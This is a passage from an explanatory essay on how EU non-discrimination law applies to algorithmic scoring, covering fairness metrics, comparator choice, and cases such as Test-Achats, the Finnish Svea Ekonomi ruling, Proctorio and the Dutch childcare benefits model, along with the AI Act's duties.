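| All applicants | 44 of 100 (44%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

If L contains only income, the bank fails by 30 percentage points. If L also contains the career gap, the bank passes perfectly.

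Conditional demographic disparity, the statistic that Wachter and colleagues recommend for automated decisions, uses the same idea. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, write the condition for fairness as

P(G = unprivileged | Ŷ = +, R = r) = P(G = unprivileged | Ŷ = −, R = r)

G is the group a person belongs to, the plus and minus signs are the good and bad outcomes, and R is an "explanatory attribute", which plays the same role as L. The formula tests whether the disadvantaged group makes up the same share of the people approved as of the people refused. With income as R, women are 37% of those approved and 68% of those refused. Once R includes the gap, the shares match. Women are 31% of both the approved and the refused among people without a gap, and 86% of both among people with one.

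Wachter and colleagues want courts to choose R, in keeping with contextual equality. Researchers who test the measure outside court have to choose R themselves. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues used prior convictions as R for data on reoffending, education for data on income, and grades for data on law school admissions. They say these choices were arbitrary because they had no access to suitable experts.

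Leaving a feature out of R can be misleading. In the 1970s, six large departments at the University of California, Berkeley, together admitted 44% of the men who applied and 30% of the women, yet women had the higher admission rate in four of them. A much larger share of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Department belongs in R if the complaint is that admissions committees preferred men, but this is much less clear if the complaint is that the university funded fewer places in the subjects women chose.

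Any rule can look fair if R includes too many features. In *TGSS*, adding "domestic worker" to R would have made the disparity disappear, so the Court's choice of the larger pool mattered. A feature can't go into R just because the contested rule uses it, or every rule that applies its own criteria consistently would pass.

### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness asks whether the same person would have got the same decision with a different protected characteristic. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed it in 2017, and Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, give the definition as

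P(Ŷ[A←a](U) = y | X, A) = P(Ŷ[A←a′](U) = y | X, A)

X is the set of recorded features other than the protected characteristic A, and y is a possible decision. U is the set of unrecorded background factors, such as talent or luck. A←a′ means setting the characteristic to its other value and recalculating everything that depends on it. This requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which others, with an equation for each feature.

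Suppose the graph for Ana's loan has an arrow from sex to career gap and another from gap to income, with these equations:

gap = 18 × A + U1  
income = 36 − gap / 4 + U2

Here A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Work out Ana's background factors. Her gap of 24 months gives U1 = 6, and her income of 30 gives U2 = 0.
2. Change A from 1 to 0.
3. Recalculate. The counterfactual man has a gap of 6 months and an income of 34.5.

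He scores 31.5 under the first bank's rule and gets the loan, so refusing Ana was counterfactually unfair. If we delete the arrow from sex to gap, and with it the 18 months, the counterfactual man has the same gap and income as Ana. The bank would then refuse him too, so refusing Ana would be counterfactually fair.

Data can show that women have longer gaps, but not whether to treat the extra months as an effect of being a woman or as a choice for which Ana is responsible. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe the causal model as an agreed view of the problem, not necessarily the only or correct one. They leave the people involved to agree on it, but the bank and Ana probably wouldn't.

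### What a court would say about the gap

If Ana's gap came from childcare, the judgments on pensions and overtime suggest how a court would approach her claim. Directive 2004/113 prohibits sex discrimination in services, including loans. The bank deducts points from men and women alike, so it would also refuse a father who had taken 24 months off to look after a child. After *Griesmar* and *Melbán*, he would be comparable to Ana. Her better claim is therefore indirect discrimination. She would have to show that the deduction affects a considerably higher percentage of women than men. It would if the bank's applicants resembled those in the table, where 60% of the women and 10% of the men have a gap.

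The bank would then have to justify the deduction. Lending to people who will repay is a legitimate aim, but the bank would need evidence that a past gap predicts missed payments among people with the same income today. It would also have to explain why it couldn't just check whether an applicant has a permanent contract. Without that evidence, the bank would have to drop the deduction, which amounts to setting w2 to 0. If the bank did have the evidence, the court might accept the deduction or find it excessive, but it is very unlikely to specify a value for w2, such as 0.2.

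Part of the gap might be maternity leave. Under the directive, worse treatment because of maternity is direct discrimination, so Ana might not need a comparator for those months. The bank records only "24 months", which could equally be maternity leave, childcare, illness or travel. No value of w2 can distinguish these cases as a court would unless the bank also records the reason for each gap, which applicants may reasonably not want to disclose.

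### Two comparators for the same claimant

Ana could compare herself with a man who has her 24-month gap or with the man she might have been, whose gap is 6 months. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024) call the first comparator *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") and the second *mutatis mutandis* ("with the appropriate adjustments").

In one example, a university grants tenure based only on the number of publications. It refused tenure to Clara, a researcher with 12. Mike also had 12 and didn't get tenure, so comparing her with him defeats her claim. But Clara is a mother, and research has found that parenthood reduces women's academic output more than men's. Vincent had 18 publications and got tenure. If Clara would have published about six more papers had she not been a mother, he may be the better comparator.

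In formal terms, a *ceteris paribus* comparator is someone with a different protected characteristic for whom

d(x, x′) ≤ t

where x is the complainant's other features, x′ is the comparator's, and t is the largest distance that still counts as similar. A *mutatis mutandis* comparator satisfies

d(g(x, a), x′) ≤ t

where a is the complainant's protected characteristic and g is a model that adjusts her features for its effects. For Clara, g turns 12 publications into 18.

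The Court of Justice has made both kinds of comparison without using these names. In *Parris*, it compared the claimant with people who married after 60, which changed the kind of relationship but kept the late date. A *mutatis mutandis* comparator would also have married earlier. In *Gillespie*, however, the Court adjusted each woman's earnings along with her pregnancy when it considered the backdated pay rise.

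Alvarez and Ruggieri think the *ceteris paribus* comparator can be useful for direct discrimination, and that it is sometimes the only one available. They developed their alternative in response to Issa Kohler-Hausmann, an American law professor, who argues that race shapes so much of a person's life that it makes no sense to imagine the same person with only race changed. She is sceptical of causal models of discrimination in general. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept her criticism of the standard comparator but think a better model can answer it.

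Vincent would be a difficult comparator for Clara in a direct discrimination claim. The university counted publications and would have refused a man with 12, so it is hard to say that it treated her worse on grounds of sex. He fits an indirect claim better, because courts there already look at how a neutral criterion affects women as a group, but the result still depends heavily on g. If motherhood actually reduced her output by three papers, her comparator has 15 publications, and nobody has said whether the university would give him tenure.

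### Situation testing with data

The computerised version of situation testing draws its comparators from people the organisation has already made decisions about, instead of sending a second customer to the shop. Alvarez and Ruggieri's 2025 paper compares a standard version, which uses *ceteris paribus* comparators, with a counterfactual version.

When a woman complains, both versions of the test find the k women whose features are closest to hers. The standard version then finds the k men closest to her, while the counterfactual version finds the k men closest to the features the causal model predicts she would have had as a man. The test subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's, and any positive difference counts as possible discrimination.

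A confidence interval shows whether chance could explain the difference. Suppose k is 15, and the bank refused nine of the 15 women and three of the 15 men. The difference is 40 percentage points, and the lower end of the paper's one-sided 95% interval is about 13 points. This is above zero, so the result is statistically significant. If the bank had refused six of the men, the difference would be 20 points and the lower end would be below zero, so the result would not be significant.

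The first experiment used invented data on 5,000 loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The data included a built-in penalty that lowered women's salaries and bank balances. The bank approved an applicant if salary plus five times the balance exceeded $225,000.

The second used real data on 21,790 applicants to American law schools, of whom 43.8% were women and 16.1% were not white. Only 505 applicants met the admission rule, which the researchers created themselves from the median entry requirements of a top law school. The results therefore don't show whether any real law school discriminated.

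| People tested | Standard, k = 15 | Counterfactual, k = 15 | Standard, k = 250 | Counterfactual, k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, loan data | 55 | 288 | 204 | 534 |
| Non-white applicants, law school data | 33 | 256 | 78 | 503 |
| Women, law school data | 77 | 78 | 484 | 493 |
| Women, law school data, significant cases only | 57 | 43 | 366 | 341 |

The counterfactual version found many more cases than the standard version in the loan data and for race. For women applying to law school, the two versions found almost the same number. Among the significant cases for these women, the standard version found more at both of these values of k, but the counterfactual version found more at the values in between.

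The loan result partly reflects the design, since the researchers built in the penalty and gave the test the equations that produced it, which a real bank would not have. The higher counts also don't mean that the counterfactual version is more accurate, because there is no independent record of who suffered discrimination. But they show that changing the comparator can greatly change the result, even when the decisions, the distance formula and the applicants stay the same.

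Adjusting a woman's features doesn't guarantee that she has a discrimination case. One woman in the paper has a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048. Her male counterfactual has a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. The bank's formula gives him about $120,000, which is still far below what he needs.

The distance formula in these tests also contains a value choice. It divides each difference by the range of that feature in the data and averages the results, so every feature has the same nominal weight. One very rich applicant would widen the range of bank balances and make everyone else's balances look more alike. The law school rule has a similar problem. It gives grades a weight of 60% and the admission test 40%, but grades go up to 4 and test scores up to 48, so grades can contribute at most 2.4 points to the total and the test 19.2.

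Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested for discrimination against non-white women. Using the counterfactual version with k at 15, they found discrimination on both grounds against eight women when they tested race and sex separately, and discrimination against 130 when they treated "non-white woman" as a single characteristic. They see this as evidence that the law should recognise intersectional discrimination as a separate category.

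The figures don't quite support that conclusion. Under EU law a claimant needs to prove discrimination on only one ground, so a woman who can prove race discrimination already has a claim. Among the cases that appeared only in the combined test, the race-only test gave average refusal rates of 93% for the non-white applicants and 23% for their white comparators, so most of these women could presumably have relied on race. The gap that *Parris* left open affects people who can't prove discrimination on either ground alone, and the experiment doesn't measure how many there were.

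### Learning the weights from past decisions

Since nobody knows the right weights, one option is to estimate them from data. *From Laws to Algorithms*, by Iritie and Lenders, builds on a method that compares pairs of people from the same protected group. The weights are set so that people who got the same decision are close together and people who got different decisions are far apart. A feature that separates approvals from refusals among women, and also among men, gets a high weight. A feature connected to the decisions only through sex or ethnic origin gets a weight of zero. Postcode may be such a feature if it mainly indicates ethnic origin.

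This is a good way to expose crude proxies, but it would not help Ana. If the bank has always refused most people with long career gaps, men and women alike, the method will give those gaps a high weight. Her nearest neighbours will then be other people with long gaps, and the test will show nothing wrong. The method takes its standard of relevance from the decisions she is challenging, just as a circular description of a law's purpose takes its standard from the law itself.

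Conditional parity requires lawyers or other experts to choose the explanatory attributes, which Iritie and Lenders consider a drawback. For a legal test, this is arguably an advantage, because a court can ask the experts for their reasons.

They fix a defect in nearest-neighbour tests. A test that always takes the 15 nearest men will take them even if they are nothing like the claimant. Their version sets a maximum distance and gives no score to anyone who has no neighbour from the other group within it. If a claimant had no score, a court would still have to consider a hypothetical comparator and any other evidence the claimant had.

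### A formal model of discrimination law

Unlike the definitions discussed so far, which start from fairness, *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) starts from UK law. UK law resembles EU law because the two developed together while the UK was in the EU.

In their model, a bank wants to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. It uses protected features, x_p, and legitimate features, x_l. Each borrower has a true probability of default, which nobody observes, and the bank's computer model estimates it. The estimation error, ε, is the estimate minus the true probability. The law's main concern, they argue, should be what they call conditional estimation parity:

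E[ε | x_p, x_l] = E[ε | x_l]

E means the average. Among people with the same legitimate features, the average error should not depend on the protected characteristic.

Suppose women and men with the same income each have a 10% risk of default, but the bank estimates 14% for the women and 10% for the men. The average error is 4 points for women and zero for men, so the bank fails both the new test and conditional parity. If the women's true risk is instead 14%, the bank still fails conditional parity but passes the new test, because its estimates are correct.

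The distinction is useful because it separates a model's errors from inequality that already exists in the world. A bank is responsible for its own errors, and an applicant can fairly object if those errors fall mostly on one group. But the bank can only observe whether a borrower defaults, so nobody can calculate how far an estimate was from that person's true probability of default. Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge that the true process is never known and that their test is hard to apply.

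The value choice is which features to treat as legitimate. A feature counts as non-legitimate if it would have no place in a true model of the outcome. Hair length, for example, may correlate with loan default because it correlates with sex, but it doesn't cause anyone to miss a payment. A postcode is legitimate for insuring a house against floods, but probably not for admitting a student to university.

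This works less well where the law forbids a feature that does predict the outcome, as with sex in *Test-Achats*. Sargeant and Magnusson agree that the law sometimes overrides true differences. But in applying their model to a Finnish credit case, they read the tribunal as holding that gender should not be part of the true process because the law prohibits its use. A prohibition doesn't change who defaults, so it would be clearer to say that sex may predict default but the bank is still forbidden to use it.

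In their model, Ana's career gap is relevant only if it would still help to predict default when the bank knew everything else that mattered. Otherwise it is irrelevant, like hair length. Even if the gap is relevant, they would still ask whether another feature predicts default equally well and is less closely connected to sex.

### What the purpose test can supply

The Court's purpose test can help someone choose the features and weights in these formulas. If the purpose of a loan decision is to predict repayment, income and debts are relevant, and height gets a weight of zero. The test also gives a reason to reject a feature whose only connection to the purpose is that the bank has always used it. The law on protected characteristics sets some weights at zero whatever the purpose.

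Finding that a feature is relevant doesn't determine how much it should count. If a court found career gaps relevant to repayment, w2 would be above zero, but Ana's comparator could still be either Ben or Cleo. Judges usually deal with such questions of degree when they consider justification, where they ask whether a rule goes too far rather than work out the correct rule. The purpose of a loan also doesn't determine how large t or k should be, or whether a causal graph needs an arrow from sex to career gaps.

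The purpose itself may be unclear. A bank that lends to make a profit, not just to be repaid, has a reason to prefer customers who pay late and owe extra interest. That would make different features relevant.

The bank could test how much the choice of w2 matters by calculating each refused applicant's closest match for every value from 0 to 1. For some applicants the match will never change, so the bank can compare their treatment without settling the weight. Ana's match changes at 0.3, so the bank knows before she complains that it needs a reason for the weight it gives career gaps.

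## Disputes over automated decisions

A bank may be able to justify the weight it gives career gaps with data on who repays. European insurers had similar data on sex differences. On average, women live longer than men and cause fewer serious road accidents, so insurers that priced policies by sex could predict their costs better. The Court of Justice nevertheless treated men and women as comparable in *Test-Achats* (C-236/09, 2011).

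### Insurance premiums for men and women

Directive 2004/113 required equal premiums for men and women in contracts concluded after 21 December 2007, but Article 5(2) let member states keep proportionate differences where sex was a determining risk factor and accurate, published data supported them. Belgium used this exception for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the exception was valid.

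Suppose insuring a young man's car costs €900 a year on average, insuring a young woman's costs €600, and there are equal numbers of each. If each group pays for its own accidents, each man pays €900 and each woman €600. If everyone pays the same, the premium is €750, and the women help to pay for the men's accidents. Both arrangements treat men and women equally by some standard. The Council argued that the exception only avoided treating different situations in the same way, which fits the first arrangement.

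In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, the Court rejected this argument. Article 5(2) drew the distinction, but the Court assessed comparability by the purpose of the directive as a whole, which aimed at equal premiums, and so found that men and women were comparable. If it had used only the purpose of Article 5(2), which was to let prices follow risk, men and women would have been in different situations wherever the data showed a difference in risk.

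The Court's choice was reasonable, because any exception looks justified when judged by its own purpose. But that baseline existed only because the Council had legislated. The Court accepted that the legislature may decide when to act and introduce equality gradually, as long as it acts coherently once it starts. Article 5(2) had no end date, so the exception could have lasted indefinitely, and the Court declared the provision invalid from 21 December 2012.

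Advocate General Kokott (2010), in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, had reached the same result by asking what insurers were using sex as a proxy for. Life expectancy also depends on a person's work, diet, smoking, sport and family circumstances. Those facts are harder to record and check than sex, but she did not accept convenience as a reason for using sex as a "substitute criterion". She did not object to assessing risk by group as such. In her view, however, an insurer could not charge people more for health cover because their skin colour affected their risk of skin cancer, and she saw no reason to give weaker protection against sex discrimination.

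Her approach is easier to apply to other scoring systems than the Court's, because a developer can ask what each feature stands in for even when no directive has set a purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) make a similar distinction. Insurers may still use a factor that correlates with sex if it affects the risk in its own right. They may therefore base premiums on a car's engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not on the driver's height or weight.

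### A refused loan in Finland

In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated area, who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him it did not have to give reasons, and later said it had relied on a statistical score. He had no record of missed payments, and the company had not asked about his income. His score therefore came from his age, sex, first language and place of residence. The system gave each group points based on how common bad credit records were among its members, so men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers.

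Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. Nobody had to find a woman who had ordered the same materials. The man would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. A court usually has to infer how the respondent would have treated a hypothetical comparator, but here anyone with access to the scoring rules could change only one entry and calculate the result.

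The tribunal prohibited the practice in decision 216/2017. The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates the decision to 21 March 2018. According to *Algorithms in credit scoring*, published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination. The tribunal set a fine of €100,000, payable only if Svea Ekonomi did not comply. The company said it would appeal but never did.

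The company argued that checking creditworthiness was an acceptable aim, and the tribunal agreed. But the tribunal defined creditworthiness by the individual's own credit behaviour, history, income and assets. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, it thought the company should have looked at facts such as debts, spending and type of employment contract. It then considered the features the company had actually used.

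| Feature | The tribunal's view |
|---|---|
| Sex | EU law prohibits its use in pricing risk |
| First language | In practice it separated people by ethnic origin, without a compelling reason |
| Place of residence | The company had no evidence that data about an area showed whether one resident could repay |
| Age | Not justified here, but possibly relevant for young people with little credit history |

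The tribunal objected to a decision based solely on "the behaviour and characteristics of others". The better reading is that a lender may learn from other borrowers which facts matter, but must then find out those facts about the applicant. A ban on any use of information about others would rule out nearly all credit scoring, since lenders know that heavy debts are a bad sign only because other people with heavy debts have failed to pay.

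Finnish law also covers more grounds than the EU directives, which prohibit discrimination in credit only on the basis of sex and ethnic origin. Under EU law alone, the man could have relied on his sex, but he could have relied on his language only if he could link it closely enough to ethnic origin.

### The same argument in Estonia

A similar dispute reached Estonia's gender equality and equal treatment commissioner in *Soo kui demograafilise tunnuse kasutamise lubatavus krediidiriski hindamisel* (2026). A person who had worked with a credit risk model complained that it gave women higher scores. The company, which sold the model's scores to lenders, replied that men and women differ in their average payment behaviour, and that including sex meant fewer good borrowers were rated as bad and fewer bad ones as good.

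This is essentially the Council's argument in *Test-Achats* that people who present different risks are in different situations. The commissioner did not discuss comparability separately. In a non-binding opinion in February 2026, he concluded that the law does not allow lenders to distinguish between men and women when assessing creditworthiness, however good the statistics, and asked them to stop using sex as an input.

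The company also said that lenders made the credit decisions. The commissioner answered that the company's scores affected people's access to credit because lenders used them. The Court of Justice had taken a similar view of data protection law in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### Exam software and a student's face

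During the pandemic, VU Amsterdam used the program Proctorio to watch students taking exams at home. The program had to detect a student's face before the exam could start. Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics, sometimes could not get in, or lost access with messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*. She suspected her dark skin was the reason.

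She complained to the national equality body, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In December 2022, the Institute accepted in interim decision 2022-146 that she had raised a presumption of discrimination, as it announced in *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). Besides her own experience, she could point to research showing that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. Her comparators were the other students, but Erasmus Magazine reported that the university had not disclosed their average login times. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to rebut the presumption.

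In its final decision (2023-111) in October 2023, the Institute found that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie, because the university showed that her problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. It did find racial discrimination in the university's slow handling of her complaint. According to Erasmus Magazine, the Institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software first, because the university had been under pressure and had relied on what Proctorio told it. A university that buys such software today, with time to test it, probably could not expect the same leniency.

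The interim decision relied largely on evidence about groups, while the final one depended on what caused one student's difficulties. Evidence about a group can support a different conclusion from evidence about one student. Suppose the software fails to find a face in 10% of logins by students with dark skin and 2% of logins by students with light skin. Students with dark skin are then at a serious disadvantage as a group. But if their failure rate were also 2%, two of every ten of their failures would still have happened, and a particular student's failure may be one of those.

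Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) reports the criticism that the Institute looked at Pocornie's case in isolation rather than at how the software works in general. The criticism is persuasive for indirect discrimination, which depends on whether a practice would put a group at a disadvantage. The university's statement, VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), is limited to "this individual case". The decision therefore gives other universities little assurance about the software.

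### Nationality and childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for closer checks. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

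The natural comparator is a Dutch citizen who filed an otherwise identical application. The model made foreign nationals more likely to be checked, though it did not itself refuse anyone's benefit. In its 2025 ruling on Danish housing estates, the Court of Justice accepted that a greater risk of losing one's lease can count as worse treatment. The same reasoning would cover a greater risk of investigation.

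Nationality had some relevance to the benefit, because foreign nationals needed lawful residence to qualify. But a permanent resident met that condition as fully as a citizen did, and the data protection authority considered the nationality data unnecessary for scoring risk. The authority applied data protection law, which requires fair processing, so it could examine the whole model without waiting for an individual parent to prove a claim. A parent relying on Directive 2000/43 would have had more difficulty, because the directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, and after *Jyske Finans* the parent would have had to link nationality to ethnic origin.

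A risk model can also produce evidence that seems to confirm its weights. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants, and 50 people in each group made mistakes. If the model leads officials to check 10% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the foreign ones, they will find about 5 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. A new model trained on those totals would treat foreign applicants as four times as risky, although both groups made mistakes equally often. The tax authority could then cite its records to argue that the groups are not comparable.

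Data-driven fraud profiling remains controversial in the Netherlands. In May 2026, a state commission called for a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination, according to headlines collected in NL Times' *State Commission against Discrimination and Racism*.

### Finding out how others were treated

The Finnish borrower knew that he had been refused credit but did not know that a woman would have received it. The Court of Justice dealt with an early version of this problem in *Danfoss* (C-109/88, 1989). A Danish employer paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements for factors such as flexibility, training and seniority. Employees could not tell how the employer calculated the supplements. Their union could show only that, in a group of 157 workers, the women earned on average 6.85% less than the men.

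The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and women's average pay is lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The Court also examined the pay criteria one at a time, much as the Finnish tribunal later did. It held that an employer could reward seniority without special justification. But if supplements for the quality of work regularly favoured men, the Court reasoned, the employer must have been misapplying the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse.

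A secret scoring model resembles Danfoss's pay system, and the same reasoning would suit it well. But a borrower would have difficulty getting the averages, because people who apply to the same lender usually don't know one another, whereas unions can collect wage figures from their members.

*Meister* (C-415/10, 2012) gives limited help to a claimant challenging an automated decision. It lets a national court draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose any information. In that case, the court could also consider that the German company did not dispute Galina Meister's qualifications but had not invited her to an interview either time she applied. A court could similarly draw conclusions from a bank's refusal to disclose any information about its scoring, although the refusal alone may not be enough for a presumption of discrimination.

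Data protection law now entitles people to more information about automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. She asked how the check worked, and the Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

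An explanation of that sort comes close to describing a hypothetical comparator. If changing "man" to "woman" changes the result, the applicant has strong evidence of direct discrimination. But what an applicant learns depends on which entry the company chooses to change. Ana, the applicant with an income of €30,000 and a 24-month career gap, scored 18 when she needed 30. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of €42,000, or that she would have got it without the career gap. Only the second answer would alert her to a possible claim of sex discrimination. For an indirect discrimination claim, she would also need to know how many women and men lose points for such gaps, which neither answer includes.

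Outsiders can sometimes produce those figures. The campaign group Global Witness paid for job advertisements on Facebook and recorded the proportions of women and men who saw them. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes by showing typically female jobs mainly to women, as Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. A woman who never saw an advertisement for a mechanic could not have known she had grounds to complain. The relevant comparison was between all the women and all the men to whom Facebook might have shown the advertisement.

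### What the AI Act requires

The list of high-risk uses in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) includes credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, monitoring students during tests, targeted job advertisements, and pricing life and health insurance. It does not include car insurance.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. Without such data, they often can't calculate how a system affects different groups. Public bodies and lenders that use these systems must also assess how the systems are likely to affect fundamental rights. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a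 high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Developers can check the current consolidated text to see whether a particular duty already binds them. A delay would not affect the discrimination directives or the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which already apply.

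The AI Act does not define a comparable situation or limit how far results may differ between groups. It refers to discrimination that other EU law prohibits, which leaves both questions to the directives and the case law. The Estonian commissioner inferred from the Act's classification of credit scoring as high-risk that lenders may not use sex as a factor. That inference is doubtful, because the classification imposes extra duties but does not ban particular factors. Directive 2004/113 is a much firmer basis for his conclusion.

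### Is the uncertainty worse for automated systems?

A developer who asks what value a fairness metric must have to be lawful will usually hear some version of "it depends", as Weerts and colleagues put it. An unpredictable baseline could matter more for software than for a human decision-maker. A manager who is unsure whether a career gap matters can talk to the applicant without settling the general question, but a scoring formula always settles it, because omitting the gap amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

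Mistakes in a formula also recur. The Finnish borrower waited about two years and eight months after the refusal for the tribunal's ruling. A lender that scored 200,000 people a year would have made roughly 530,000 decisions in that time. If a wrong weight changed 1% of them, it would have affected about 5,300 people by the time the tribunal ruled.

However, employers and legislatures have always had to choose rules without knowing what a court would decide, and their mistakes recur too. The Greek police applied one minimum height to every candidate, and Spain applied one pension supplement to the whole country. A written rule can also help a claimant. An expert with access to a scoring system can rerun a decision with a different applicant in seconds, which nobody can do with a manager's decision. A lender that loses a case can recalculate the score of every man it refused, using the points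 it gave women, and find out who should have got a loan.

These advantages depend on somebody seeing the rule. In Finland the Ombudsman had to investigate for more than a year, and in Estonia the complaint came from someone who had worked with the model. A system that learns from data may contain nothing a person would recognise as a rule. Outsiders can still test it by changing the inputs, but they need to know which inputs to try.

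Several of these disputes did not arise from an unpredictable baseline. Article 5 of Directive 2004/113 covers "insurance and related financial services", and the exception allowing the use of sex ended in December 2012. Svea Ekonomi refused its customer credit in 2015. The Estonian company was still defending the use of sex more than a decade after *Test-Achats*. The uncertainty about the exam software was mainly factual, and the university could have reduced it by testing the software on students with different skin tones.

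The argument about unpredictability is much stronger for features that appear neutral, such as career gaps and postcodes. Whether using them is discriminatory depends on how a court describes the purpose, which pool it chooses and how much disparity it accepts, so a lender could be wrong even after taking careful legal advice.

That uncertainty can encourage organisations to do things that make them look safer without changing how they treat anyone. A developer may delete sex from the data and assume the problem is solved, although Sargeant and Magnusson point out that exact proxies remain, such as pregnancy or a state pension age that differs by sex. Another may avoid collecting data on ethnic origin, which makes any disparity harder to find. A buyer may rely on the supplier's assurances.

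### What a developer can record

Developers can't settle the baseline for a court, but they can write down the one they chose and why. The record should start with the purpose, in terms specific enough to exclude something. "Improving decisions" would make almost any feature relevant, while "estimating whether this applicant will repay this loan" would not. It should then connect each feature to that purpose and say which alternatives the developer rejected. For Ana's bank, the entry on career gaps might look like this:

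| Item | What the bank would record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate whether the applicant will repay this loan |
| Reason for the feature | Evidence that a past gap predicts missed payments among people with the same income and type of job today |
| Effect | The percentages of women and of men whom the bank refuses because of the gap, with the pool and the date |
| Rejected alternatives | Leaving the gap out, or checking for a permanent contract instead, with the loss of accuracy in each case |
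| Sensitivity | The weights at which refused applicants would get the loan, or would have a different closest match |

The AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to describe the system's main design choices and assumptions, including assumptions about the people it will be used on, and what it is designed to optimise.

The rejected alternatives are likely to matter most in court, because a respondent justifying indirect discrimination must explain why a less harmful rule would not have worked. A lender that compares two models before launch has figures to present, and is less likely to discover only after a complaint that the simpler model would have done just as well. Sargeant and Magnusson add that the alternatives should include not using an algorithm at all, and that developers should be willing to abandon a system if they can't explain the differences it produces.

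Such a record doesn't make a choice lawful. A court may describe the purpose more generally than the developer did, as the Court of Justice did with Spain's pension supplement, and different features then become relevant. The record may also help the claimant by showing that the developer knew about a disparity and accepted it. That risk is a reason to make the decision carefully, but it hardly justifies keeping no record.

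Some countries also let an organisation ask an equality body about its own conduct before anyone complains. The company behind the Dutch dating app Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm disadvantaged non-white users, and asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about it. In September 2023, the Institute decided that the suspicion was justified and that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps*).
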